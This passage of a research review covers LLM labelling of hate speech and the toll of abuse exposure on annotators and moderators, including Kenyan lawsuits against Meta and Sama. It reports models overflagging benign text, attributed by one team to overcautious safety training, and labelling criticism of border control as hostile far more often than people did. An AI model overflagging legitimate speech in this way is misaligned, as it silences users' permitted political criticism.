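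Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, answered the same questions for the whole pool. The researchers then trained four small pretrained language models on each set of labels and tested them against the crowd's majority labels. The table gives macro F1 out of 100, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training labels | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
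|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | Own hardware | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the crowd's when there were equal numbers of each. Using six and a half times as many GPT-5.2 labels raised the scores of three classifiers by 2.4 to 4.5 points but lowered german-bert's. Qwen3.5's labels roughly matched the human ones. The ranking for GPT-5.2 stayed the same when the researchers scored the classifiers against the spread of the crowd's votes instead of the majority vote.

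The human training labels could have been better. Each came from one crowd worker, and the researchers paid for three hours of work in the main round, which allows about ten seconds per comment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would beat a panel of annotators or an expert.

The human training labels were also cheaper than the table suggests. The table's $316 is a proportional share of the $416 spent on all 5,000 comments, but the 1,200 comments with several annotators took up more than half of the judgements. Based on the payments for the main round, the human training labels cost about $165, which is about six times as much as GPT-5.2's, rather than ten times. A team that used GPT-5.2 for the training labels and people for the other 1,200 comments would have spent about $280 instead of $416. The saving would be much larger for a bigger collection, because the test set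 doesn't have to grow with it.

The researchers also tried to reduce human labelling through active learning, in which people in each round label the comments with the least certain classifier predictions. This did not reliably work better than labelling random comments, perhaps because the pool contained only comments about immigration.

Splitting the question in two helped the model as well as the annotators. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the pool as hostile when asked a single question and 21.8% when asked two. With the single question, it tended to treat any negative comment that mentioned immigration as an attack on immigrants. With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on the two-question answers scored 1.8 to 5.0 points higher than those trained on the single-question answers, but most of this advantage disappeared with the full pool.

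People would have marked less than 21.7% of the whole pool as hostile. The crowd's rate in the 1,200 comments was 21.7%, close to the 21.8%, only because the researchers had deliberately added extra hostile-looking comments to that sample. In the sample, the crowd confirmed 61% of GPT-5.2's "hostile" labels, about as often as one crowd worker would have confirmed another's, given how much the workers agreed.

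### Errors made with high confidence

A classifier can gain recall by flagging more comments, so the balance of its errors also matters. Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged an average of 2.13 comments for each hostile one they missed. The ratio was 2.15 for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's full set and 3.23 for those trained on Qwen3.5's.

Classifiers trained on model labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors, depending on the classifier, were made with over 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. The model-labelled training sets were also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

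High-confidence errors are a problem for a platform whose moderators review only the cases its classifier is unsure about. Suppose a classifier makes 180 errors, about as many as these classifiers made on the test comments, and moderators review everything below 90% confidence. Between 4 and 25 of the errors would escape review if the classifier was trained on human labels, and between 20 and 54 if it was trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

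Human training labels don't prevent all such errors. One commenter wrote that we take people as they are and not as they should be, then added an emoji and the word "Leitkultur", a loaded term for a national culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. The commenter could be sarcastically mocking either the term or the tolerant sentence. Classifiers trained on each of the three kinds of label gave the same wrong answer, with confidence between 88% and 94%.

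### Whose definition does the model apply?

Commercial moderation services apply their own definitions. Weber and colleagues compared two of them, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API, with GPT-4o on the 1,592 German newspaper comments whose labels they also rechecked. Perspective scores toxicity and had no category for sexist comments. The Moderation API covers 11 categories, including self-harm and sexual content, and they counted a comment as hate speech if it triggered any of these. Only GPT-4o received the dataset's own definition, in prompts with zero, one or four examples.

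GPT-4o did better than both services. It also scored about five points higher than a classifier trained on the dataset's own comments, on a measure that gives recall extra weight. The comparison with the services is partly a test of definitions, because they were built to detect something slightly different from what the annotators had labelled. GPT-4o still has a practical advantage, because a newspaper can rewrite a prompt but can't change the definition built into a closed service. The tools date from June 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current versions.

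Weber and colleagues gave recall extra weight because moderators at these newspapers read every comment anyway, so a false alarm adds little work. A platform that deleted flagged comments automatically would need to give precision more weight and might prefer a different tool.

Putting a definition in the prompt only partly replaces what a model has already learned about a concept. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on 1,000 posts from each of five toxicity datasets. Given only the name of the category, the models matched 80.3% of the labels on average. Adding the dataset's definition raised this to 82.0%. Across all prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected only 34.8% of their initial errors and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

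The models did change their labels when the researchers gave them another dataset's definition. They flagged too few posts under two narrow definitions of hate speech, by 7 and 12 percentage points, and too many under two broad definitions of toxicity, by 9 and 13 points. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a team that pasted in the wrong definition could not detect the mistake from the confidence scores.

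Some of the errors that the models failed to correct were probably mistakes in the datasets. One borrowed definition matched the labels slightly better than the datasets' own definitions did (82.6% against 82.0%). All nine models are older than GPT-5.2, and newer models may follow instructions more closely. But definitions are easy to test, and the choice can matter a lot. On a set of news comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition in the prompt.

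### Do models share annotators' biases?

Recent models tend to flag more than people do. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the Measuring Hate Speech scale, which estimates how readily each annotator flags comments separately from how hateful the comments are. All nine reported signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human annotator. They were especially likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and reluctance to flag).

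*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini also tends to over-label text as hateful. Its labels matched the human ones 87% of the time, but it called 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless. The survey of abuse detection describes a similar pattern in older chat models, which one research team attributed to safety training that makes models overly cautious.

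The models' thresholds also depended on which group a comment was about. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general strictness predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. Comments about gay people generally had to be more hostile before the models flagged them. The scale is based on American crowd workers' ratings, so these gaps show where the models differ from those workers, but not whose ratings are right.

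The evidence on dialect is clearer because the texts were matched. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote each of 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American English. Of 19 models, 18 labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average, and all 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points. The sample is small, and Törnberg made the texts by applying grammatical features systematically, so results for real tweets may differ. But dialect must account for the gap here, because the content was identical.

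A routine check against human labels could easily miss this bias. A random sample of 300 posts may include only a handful in the dialect. And if annotators share the bias, as Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests some do, their labels will match the model's mistakes. Switching models is unlikely to help, since the 19 models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China.

Evidence is mixed on whether assigning a model political views changes what it flags. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), models answered as people with assigned political views. One small model flagged more posts when given a left-leaning persona, whichever side the posts attacked. Two larger models flagged more attacks on their persona's own side. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found no link between a persona's politics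 and its decisions about hateful memes. Political insults may leave more room for partisanship than memes do. Neither result shows which way a model leans without an assigned view.

The TikTok study has more direct evidence of a problem with political speech. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled comments about border control as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did, with every prompt and setting the researchers tried. Few comments were affected, so the overall scores barely changed. But a platform that removed comments based on these labels could suppress the criticism of border policy that the two questions were meant to protect.

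### Do models hide disagreement?

If a team ran one model three times and treated the answers as three annotators' votes, the votes would nearly always agree, as they did in Reiter and colleagues' experiment, but only because they came from the same model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that using models for contested tasks such as hate speech detection risks losing the useful information in human disagreement, because models agree with each other more than people do.

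*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* reports that models also struggle to predict when people will disagree, even when they predict the majority label well. Training models to reason step by step generally improved their predictions of the majority label but worsened their predictions of disagreement. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models are often overconfident about offensive posts on which people are divided, though training on such posts helps.

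Asking models for probabilities recovers some of the lost information. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared the answers of three models with the spread of human votes on 2,235 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech data. For all three, the probabilities were closer to the human votes than the single most likely label was. For Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the average distance was 0.178 with probabilities and 0.232 with the single label, where 0 is a perfect match.

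### Combining model labels with a few human ones

Wang and Li's main subject is how to use imperfect model labels to estimate something about a whole collection, such as how much more hate speech one platform has than another. The method needs people to label only a random sample. In its simplest form, it is

estimate = (average model prediction for all posts) + (average of human label − model prediction in the sample)

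Suppose a model's estimated probabilities that posts are hateful average 30% over 10,000 posts. People label 300 of these posts and find 20% hateful, while the model's probabilities for the same posts average 31%. The model is 11 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 30 − 11 = 19%. If the model's predictions follow the human labels closely, the differences are small and consistent, and the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the 300 labels alone. If the predictions are useless, the corrected estimate is still right on average but no more precise.

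The researchers tested a more elaborate version on 2,974 comments, comparing the rate of hate speech on Twitter and YouTube with the rate on Reddit. With 300 human-labelled comments and no model, the typical error was 5.23 percentage points. Adding a model's probabilities cut it to between 4.66 and 4.81 points, depending on the model. If errors shrink with sample size in the usual way, people would have had to label about 50 to 70 more comments to get the same improvement without a model.

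Using a model's probabilities instead of its single best label contributed little of that gain on this data. With 150 human-labelled comments, probabilities saved 5.7% of the human labelling for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen3-32B and almost none for GPT-5.6 Luna.

On these comments, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected labels had the smallest error, 3.26 points. The researchers could see this only because they had human labels for the whole collection. On a dataset of news sentences, the same model's uncorrected labels were less accurate than the corrected ones. A team with no human labels can't tell whether the corrected or uncorrected labels are more accurate on its own data.

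The method corrects averages and comparisons but not the labels of individual posts, so a moderator can't use it to decide whether to remove the bus reply. It also treats the human labels as correct, so if the annotators missed a coded insult, the correction would move the estimate towards their mistake.

### Who still reads the worst posts?

Hakimi and colleagues cite reducing people's exposure to harmful content as a reason for using models. Models did reduce exposure for the training labels, because nobody had to read most of the 25,974 comments. But six people still read 5,000 of them, many more than once, and the researchers had chosen those comments to include extra hostility. Test sets need enough hateful posts to be useful, so the people who label them read more hate than they would in an ordinary sample.

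Reviewing only flagged posts also increases the share of hostile content that people read. Hakimi and colleagues recommend that people check whatever a classifier flags, especially on topics where models and people disagree. If moderators had read only the 5,651 comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile, they would have skipped 78% of the pool, and most of the skipped comments would have been harmless. But about six in ten of the comments they read would have been hostile, compared with at most about two in ten in the pool.

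The survey of abuse detection suggests that models could reduce this burden in other ways, for example by summarising long threads for reviewers. It still leaves ambiguous cases and quality checks to people, including the annotators who make reference labels, the researchers who settle disputed labels and the moderators who handle flagged posts and appeals. Moderators at the German newspapers in Weber and colleagues' study read every comment.

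Dropping the human reference labels would spare annotators more exposure to hateful posts, but it would harm the people whose posts are labelled. Without human labels, Hakimi and colleagues could not have discovered that their models overflagged comments about border control. Some checks need more human labels than a random sample provides, such as labels for extra posts in African American English from people who know the dialect. Reiter and colleagues' results suggest that a team should also repeat its checks whenever it changes the model or the layout of the task. Replacing annotators with models therefore makes the most sense for large training sets with detailed guidelines, but the evidence doesn't support it for the smaller sets used to check whether the labels are right.

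## What does labelling abusive content do to annotators?

Models have not removed the need for people to read hateful posts, but the amount varies widely between jobs. In Tonneau and colleagues' random samples, an annotator came across about 87 hateful tweets in 30,000. Waseem and Hovy searched for hateful tweets before labelling, and 5,355 of their roughly 17,000 tweets were racist or sexist. A crowd worker on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset read 26 comments in total. Some outsourced content moderators, who review reported posts for platforms, handle 700 to 1,000 cases in one shift, which can include videos of torture.

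Nearly all the research on psychological harm is about content moderators, whose work least resembles labelling tweets for a university. The findings may not apply to annotators who only read text.

### Vicarious trauma

Vicarious trauma is the harm that people can suffer when their work repeatedly exposes them to other people's trauma. Psychologists developed the idea to describe the effects on therapists who treat survivors of abuse. *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (Al Emadi and Zaghouani, 2024), a review of the risks to hate speech annotators, lists intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and avoidance among the symptoms, all of which are also typical of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

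*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains the harm through social fear learning, in which people learn to fear something by watching it hurt someone else. This is often useful, as when someone who sees a car crash on television starts to avoid a dangerous junction. But a moderator who watches violence every day learns fear in the same way, and ordinary things can then trigger memories of the videos. Learning fear by observation leads to lasting illness less often than direct danger does, but emergency dispatchers and journalists also develop PTSD from indirect exposure.

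American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, allows a PTSD diagnosis after repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events. Exposure through electronic media counts only if it is part of a person's job, so a moderator who watches videos of killings can qualify. The bus reply describes no traumatic event, so an annotator could read thousands of similar posts, and feel much worse for it, without meeting this part of the definition. A questionnaire about PTSD may not detect effects of hateful text such as anger or distrust. Annotators who belong to the group under attack may also feel that the posts are about them.

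### Students, researchers and crowd workers

Al Emadi and Zaghouani conclude that long exposure to hate speech harms annotators and researchers mentally and physically, but they found no research on annotators. They planned interviews and a survey, but did not have time to get ethics approval. Their conclusion therefore rests on studies of moderators and other professions, and on their own experience of building Arabic hate speech datasets, which they describe as challenging.

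They argue that annotators have a harder job than moderators because they must read each item carefully, citing a blog post by a crowdwork company. This may be true of some annotators, but a student who labels 200 tweets in an afternoon sees far less than a full-time moderator, and usually sees no images.

How much abuse researchers and students see depends largely on the sampling method. Racist or sexist tweets were about a hundred times as common in Waseem and Hovy's search results as hateful tweets were in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample, though the definitions differ. The person who checks the labels, who was the first author in Tonneau and colleagues' study, may have the most concentrated exposure.

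Crowd workers usually see only a few posts per dataset, but they can take on many such tasks for different teams, so a research team doesn't know how many hateful posts a worker reads in a week. Some may also continue with a task that upsets them because they worry about losing pay, a concern that came up in the misogyny study's interviews.

Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* includes a case study of Remotasks, an online platform for data work, in Kenya. Workers there had little job security or social protection. They faced sudden dismissal, and worked unpaid overtime to meet targets that clients had not disclosed to them. These findings concern working conditions, while how crowd workers react psychologically to hateful text remains mostly guesswork.

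### Surveys of moderators

Ruth Spence and colleagues first surveyed moderators through anonymous online questionnaires. They could not tell how many people had seen the invitation, and moderators who felt harmed by their work may have been more likely to respond. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) tried to reduce this problem by surveying a single international company, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. They measured distress with the CORE-10, a ten-question survey about the previous week with a total score from 0 to 40.

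| | Earlier online surveys | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing, on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was lower in the company, which fits the suspicion that distressed moderators were over-represented in the earlier surveys. But the company's moderators were also younger, mostly in Asia rather than Europe, and had spent an average of 21 months in the job rather than 52. The company-wide rate of moderate to severe distress could be anywhere from about 20% to about 40%, depending on how many of the 40 people who did not reply were affected.

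Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and almost nine points higher on a scale of secondary and vicarious trauma. On both measures, those who saw it weekly or monthly scored about the same as those who saw it less often, so the risk seems to rise mainly with daily exposure.

The survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing. A moderator who is already depressed may answer "daily" about posts a colleague would barely notice, so some of the association could arise because distress raises reported exposure. About 77% of the moderators had seen hate speech and 34% had seen child sexual abuse material, but the analysis did not separate the effects of different kinds of content.

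Half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support into moderation said that the change had improved their wellbeing.

Gauthier and colleagues used more specific measures. They first gave questionnaires to 166 moderators at contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who averaged three hours a day on distressing content. Then they compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in the Seattle group.

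| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD cutoff on a questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD at interview | Not interviewed | 1 person | Nobody |
| Above the depression cutoff on a questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder at interview | Not interviewed | 3 people | Nobody |
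| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD cutoff, but interviewers diagnosed only one person, so at most 20% of those above the cutoff had a PTSD diagnosis. If the same were true of the international sample, about 5% of those moderators would have PTSD, not 26%. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on so few people, but it shows why screening scores shouldn't be reported as diagnoses. Gauthier and colleagues compare their questionnaire results with rates of diagnosed disorders in the general population (up to 8.4% for PTSD in a year), which exaggerates the gap.

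The study's most striking result is that US moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. Three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had one, so the ratio depends on how the researchers adjusted for the zero. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed in mood disorders.

The large gap in PTSD severity at interview is also less informative than it looks. Moderators averaged about five points on an 80-point scale, while the comparison group of 26 labellers and support staff averaged almost zero. But interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying traumatic exposure, and they counted only one such person in the comparison group. The other 25 evidently scored zero automatically. On the questionnaire, 17 of the 26 had reported a traumatic event, so the interview probably counted mainly exposure at work.

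The US moderators were more likely to have had major depression at some point in their lives (58%, compared with 27%), but some of them may have had it before they took the job. None of these studies assessed people before they started moderating, so researchers can't separate the effects of the work from differences that already existed. The comparison group also drank more heavily, so it may not represent healthy employees well.

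Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of distressing content, probably because most of the moderators had similar hours. The strongest predictor of depression was a questionnaire about negative thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", but this is close to circular because such thoughts are part of depression. A more useful finding is that moderators who thought their employers cared less about wellbeing had more symptoms of depression in both samples, although unhappy people may also judge their employers more harshly.

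Surveys of current staff are also biased towards underestimating harm, because they miss moderators who became too ill to work. Following the same people over time would help. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators for 18 months while they used a psychological support programme, so it can't show how moderators fare without one. In *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), psychiatrists in Barcelona, describe a moderator with PTSD. A case report like this supports the claim that the work can cause the disorder but doesn't show how often it does.

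The surveys are reasonable evidence that a sizeable minority of moderators are in distress and that daily exposure makes it worse, but much weaker evidence that a quarter of moderators have PTSD.

### Quotas, pay and secrecy

The moderators in Seattle worked under unusually good conditions, and 58% earned at least $90,000 a year. In 2024, the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, many of them at subcontractors of Meta, OpenAI or TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some moderators in Colombia and Kenya said they had only 7 to 12 seconds for each case. A moderator who handles 700 to 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 29 to 41 seconds for each, so 7 to 12 seconds can't be the average for a whole shift unless moderators spend much of it on other things.

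Bonuses for speed and accuracy made up as much as 70% of some workers' pay, so missing a target could cost them most of their income. Workers reported insomnia, hair loss, depression and suicidal thoughts, and one had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. Some said supervisors threatened them if they took more than 90 minutes of wellbeing breaks a week. Interviews like these are good evidence of what happens in the industry but not of how common it is, because people who agree to talk to a labour rights group may have had worse experiences than their colleagues.

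The best-known account of workers who labelled only text is a January 2023 report in TIME magazine. TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled text for OpenAI to train a filter for ChatGPT. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The text included hate speech and detailed descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide.

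Workers told TIME they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70 and said licensed therapists were available. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Four interviews are very little evidence, and these passages were far more graphic than most hate speech, but the workers' accounts are a reason not to assume that text is harmless because it contains no pictures.

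Many outsourced workers also sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Equidem, these agreements stop workers from reporting abuse or seeking care. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. The secrecy may have harmed the moderators, or those who felt unwell may have withdrawn from others.

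### The lawsuits

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who blamed their work for PTSD and other conditions. The settlement covered 11,250 people. Each would get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could get more. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the work had made the moderators ill.

Kenya has become the main place for such claims outside the United States. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama handled most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi. In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator who had led more than 100 colleagues in a campaign over their working conditions. Motaung and other workers later told TIME about trauma and pay as low as $1.50 an hour.

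In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Kenya*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the case, lists Motaung's main allegations, including that the job paid about $2.20 an hour for reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the adverts did not mention such content. The lawsuit alleges that this was human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta declined to comment directly, but has said that it takes its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

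A larger case followed after Meta's moderation work at Sama ended in early 2023 and more than 200 people lost their jobs. In March, 183 moderators (185 in later reports) sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. They allege unfair dismissal and say Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

Meta argued in both cases that it could not be sued in Kenya, because it is not based there and had not employed the moderators. Toussaint Nothias, a researcher at New York University who has followed the cases, describes how the courts responded. In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case, partly because the company earns money from users and advertising in Kenya. Another judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in its software. That judge also issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook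 to provide them with medical and psychological care.

Mediation failed in 2023, and the moderators' lawyer accused the companies of stalling. The court later refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals, allowing both cases to go to trial. In February 2026 the employment court postponed another ruling, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and the claimants feared further delay.

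The most dramatic medical claims come from the larger case, in which psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of the moderators about a year after they had stopped working for Facebook. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that he found many still showed signs of PTSD and major depression. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, a short news item, reports that 81% had severe PTSD symptoms.

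That figure is far above any in the surveys, for several possible reasons. These moderators described working eight to ten hours a day, compared with about three to five hours of distressing content in Gauthier and colleagues' samples. Some had watched footage from wars in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and many had lost their jobs. They were also suing their former employer, and a group of claimants is likely to include a higher proportion of ill people than a random sample of moderators. Nobody has compared them with former moderators who did not sue, so the figure describes only these claimants. The courts have not yet ruled on what caused their symptoms.

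Meta, Sama and Majorel have denied the allegations in court and said that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. In an AFP report carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA, Meta said it requires subcontractors to make psychological support available around the clock. Sama said it could not comment on ongoing cases. The moderators also claim that colleagues in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20 an hour, eight or nine times as much as they did.

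A third group of Sama workers sued Meta and Sama in 2026 over data labelling. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that the 30 claimants labelled images, video and audio, including recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, to train AI. One claimant says the first task contained only sexual content, which the job description had not mentioned. They also allege that some material showed child sexual abuse, and that the company responded to protests with a non-disclosure agreement.

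Another claimant filed schedules showing that working time rose from seven hours to eight hours and 26 minutes, while breaks fell from 46 minutes to 30. The group wants the court to void the non-disclosure agreements and award Sh3.6 billion, about $28 million. Muthoni also puts the claim at Sh100 million each, which would total only Sh3 billion for 30 people.

Meta had ended the labelling contract after press reports about the glasses. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that workers got six days' notice. Meta said Sama had failed to meet its standards, without specifying which. Sama said nobody had told it of any shortcomings. Labour advocates called the decision retaliation for the leaks. In April 2026 Sama cut 1,108 jobs, according to Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, and said its staff had always received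 living wages and on-site counselling.

In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, published by TIME on November 9, 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported that Sama was closing. He had seen a letter in which the company told creditors that it was liquidating its assets. Sama cited lawsuits, but it had also lost its Meta contract that year, so the lawsuits may not be the whole reason.

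Sama's liquidation makes the argument over who employed the workers more important. If the workers win, Sama may have little money left, and their compensation could depend on whether the courts hold Meta responsible. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, has asked for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the group objects to a model in which workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach.

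A Spanish court has ruled that one moderator's mental illness was work-related, Spence and DeMarco note. In a newer Spanish case, a union wants a court to cancel 2,062 redundancies at a Telus subsidiary in Barcelona that moderated for Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers laid off had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, and the union calls this retaliation. Telus had attributed the layoffs to the end of its contract with Meta.

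### Distress, quotas and label quality

Distressed or hurried people probably label less accurately, but none of these studies compared moderators' symptoms with the quality of their decisions. A third of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey said the company's wellbeing service made them more productive, but this is their own impression, and productivity may only mean speed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest using slower reactions and lower efficiency as warning signs of stress, but they did not test whether these accompany worse decisions.

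Quotas could push moderators towards the keyword-spotting that labelling functions do automatically, because reacting to familiar words is the quickest way to label. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a moderator can read 28 to 48 words in 7 to 12 seconds, while a full-length tweet can run to about 50. That leaves no time to look up the news story behind the bus reply or check an unclear case against detailed guidelines.

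Bonuses for accuracy can also distort labels if the company measures accuracy by agreement with an auditor. If a moderator recognises a coded insult that the auditor usually misses, labelling it correctly could reduce the moderator's bonus. The moderator then has a reason to copy the auditor's mistake, which would increase agreement but make the labels worse.

Distress could make annotators label too little or too much as hateful. Al Emadi and Zaghouani describe emotional numbing as a common defence, and a numbed annotator may stop noticing milder hate. An annotator who has become constantly alert may see hostility in harmless posts. The Rasch model that Kennedy and colleagues used could detect either change as a shift in an annotator's strictness. If numbness raised strictness by 0.5 units, an annotator who used to choose the more hateful of two answers half the time would now do so 38%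 of the time. Majority voting would not correct the error if everyone on a team became numb in the same way.

A dataset's builders could cheaply test whether exposure to abusive content changes how annotators label. They could mix the same harmless and borderline posts into the first and last hours of a shift, and again several weeks later, and record how each annotator's answers change. They would need to vary the posts enough that people did not remember their earlier answers, and to ask about distress separately so that they could compare it with the changes in labelling. They should also include annotators who leave, as far as possible. If the people most affected by hateful posts quit first, the labels will come increasingly from those least troubled by them, and agreement may even improve.

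## What is owed to annotators and to the people whose posts are labelled?

Researchers who experiment on people usually have to submit their plans to an ethics committee, but it is less clear whether they must do so before hiring annotators. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues against the view, which it describes as common, that researchers owe crowd workers a fair wage and little else.

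The Belmont Report, a 1978 American document, sets out three principles that shape research rules in many countries. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means weighing the benefits of research against its risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly.

American universities apply these principles through a federal regulation, the Final Rule, which requires ethics review for most research on human subjects, meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains information. Annotators who judge whether the bus reply is hateful may reveal their politics, whereas marking the verbs in a sentence reveals almost nothing about the person doing it. For this reason, Shmueli and colleagues consider it unclear whether crowd workers are human subjects.

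A researcher who stores worker codes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, holds identifiable private information, because each code is tied to a person's Amazon account. A web search for the code can turn up product reviews the worker wrote. Only the ethics committee can decide that a project is exempt from full review.

Shmueli and colleagues advise weighing the risks of each task whether or not the Final Rule applies. They don't want to declare every crowd worker a human subject. That could burden universities with paperwork that companies avoid, since the rule does not cover research in industry. The case for review is strong for hate speech, because repeated exposure to abuse may pose more than the "minimal risk" that qualifies a study for a quicker review.

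### Consent, stopping and pay

In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) recommend steps for protecting people who work with harmful text. The research team should assess the risks and brief everyone before work starts, hold regular check-ins, limit how much harmful text each person reads, provide psychological support, and debrief everyone at the end. They also recommend giving annotators an anonymous way to comment, since some people won't tell a professor that the work is upsetting them.

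Both papers give less attention to informed consent and the freedom to stop, but these follow from respect for persons. Consent means little unless annotators know roughly what they will read, how much of it will be hateful, and what the team will publish about them. Some of the moderators suing in Kenya allege that job adverts left out this kind of information.

Annotators aren't really free to stop if they lose the pay for a half-finished batch. A team can pay them for every post they read and let them skip posts, but it should record the skips, because if the people most hurt by a kind of post skip it, the remaining annotators decide its label.

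Paying per post also means that careful annotators earn less per hour. If a team pays five cents a post and expects each to take 12 seconds, the expected rate is $15 an hour, but an annotator who spends 30 seconds on each post to check the guidelines earns $6 an hour. Mechanical Turk reports the time each task took, so a team can work out what people earned per hour and top up their pay. Very high pay, however, may tempt people to accept work that they know will harm them.

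Few researchers report what they paid crowd workers. Shmueli and colleagues searched 6,776 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowd workers. Of these, 122 mentioned payment, sometimes just the cost per task, and 14 mentioned ethics review. The *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, reports that crowd workers often earn less than $2 an hour, even before unpaid extra work is counted. That figure comes from older studies and may be out of date.

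### What dataset builders report

Hate speech researchers seem to do somewhat better on ethics review. Among the papers behind the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 14 (roughly one in ten) reported approval or an exemption, compared with one in 50 of the crowdsourcing papers. Another 27 discussed ethical questions without mentioning a review. Newer papers were more likely to cover ethics, so publication date may explain part of the difference.

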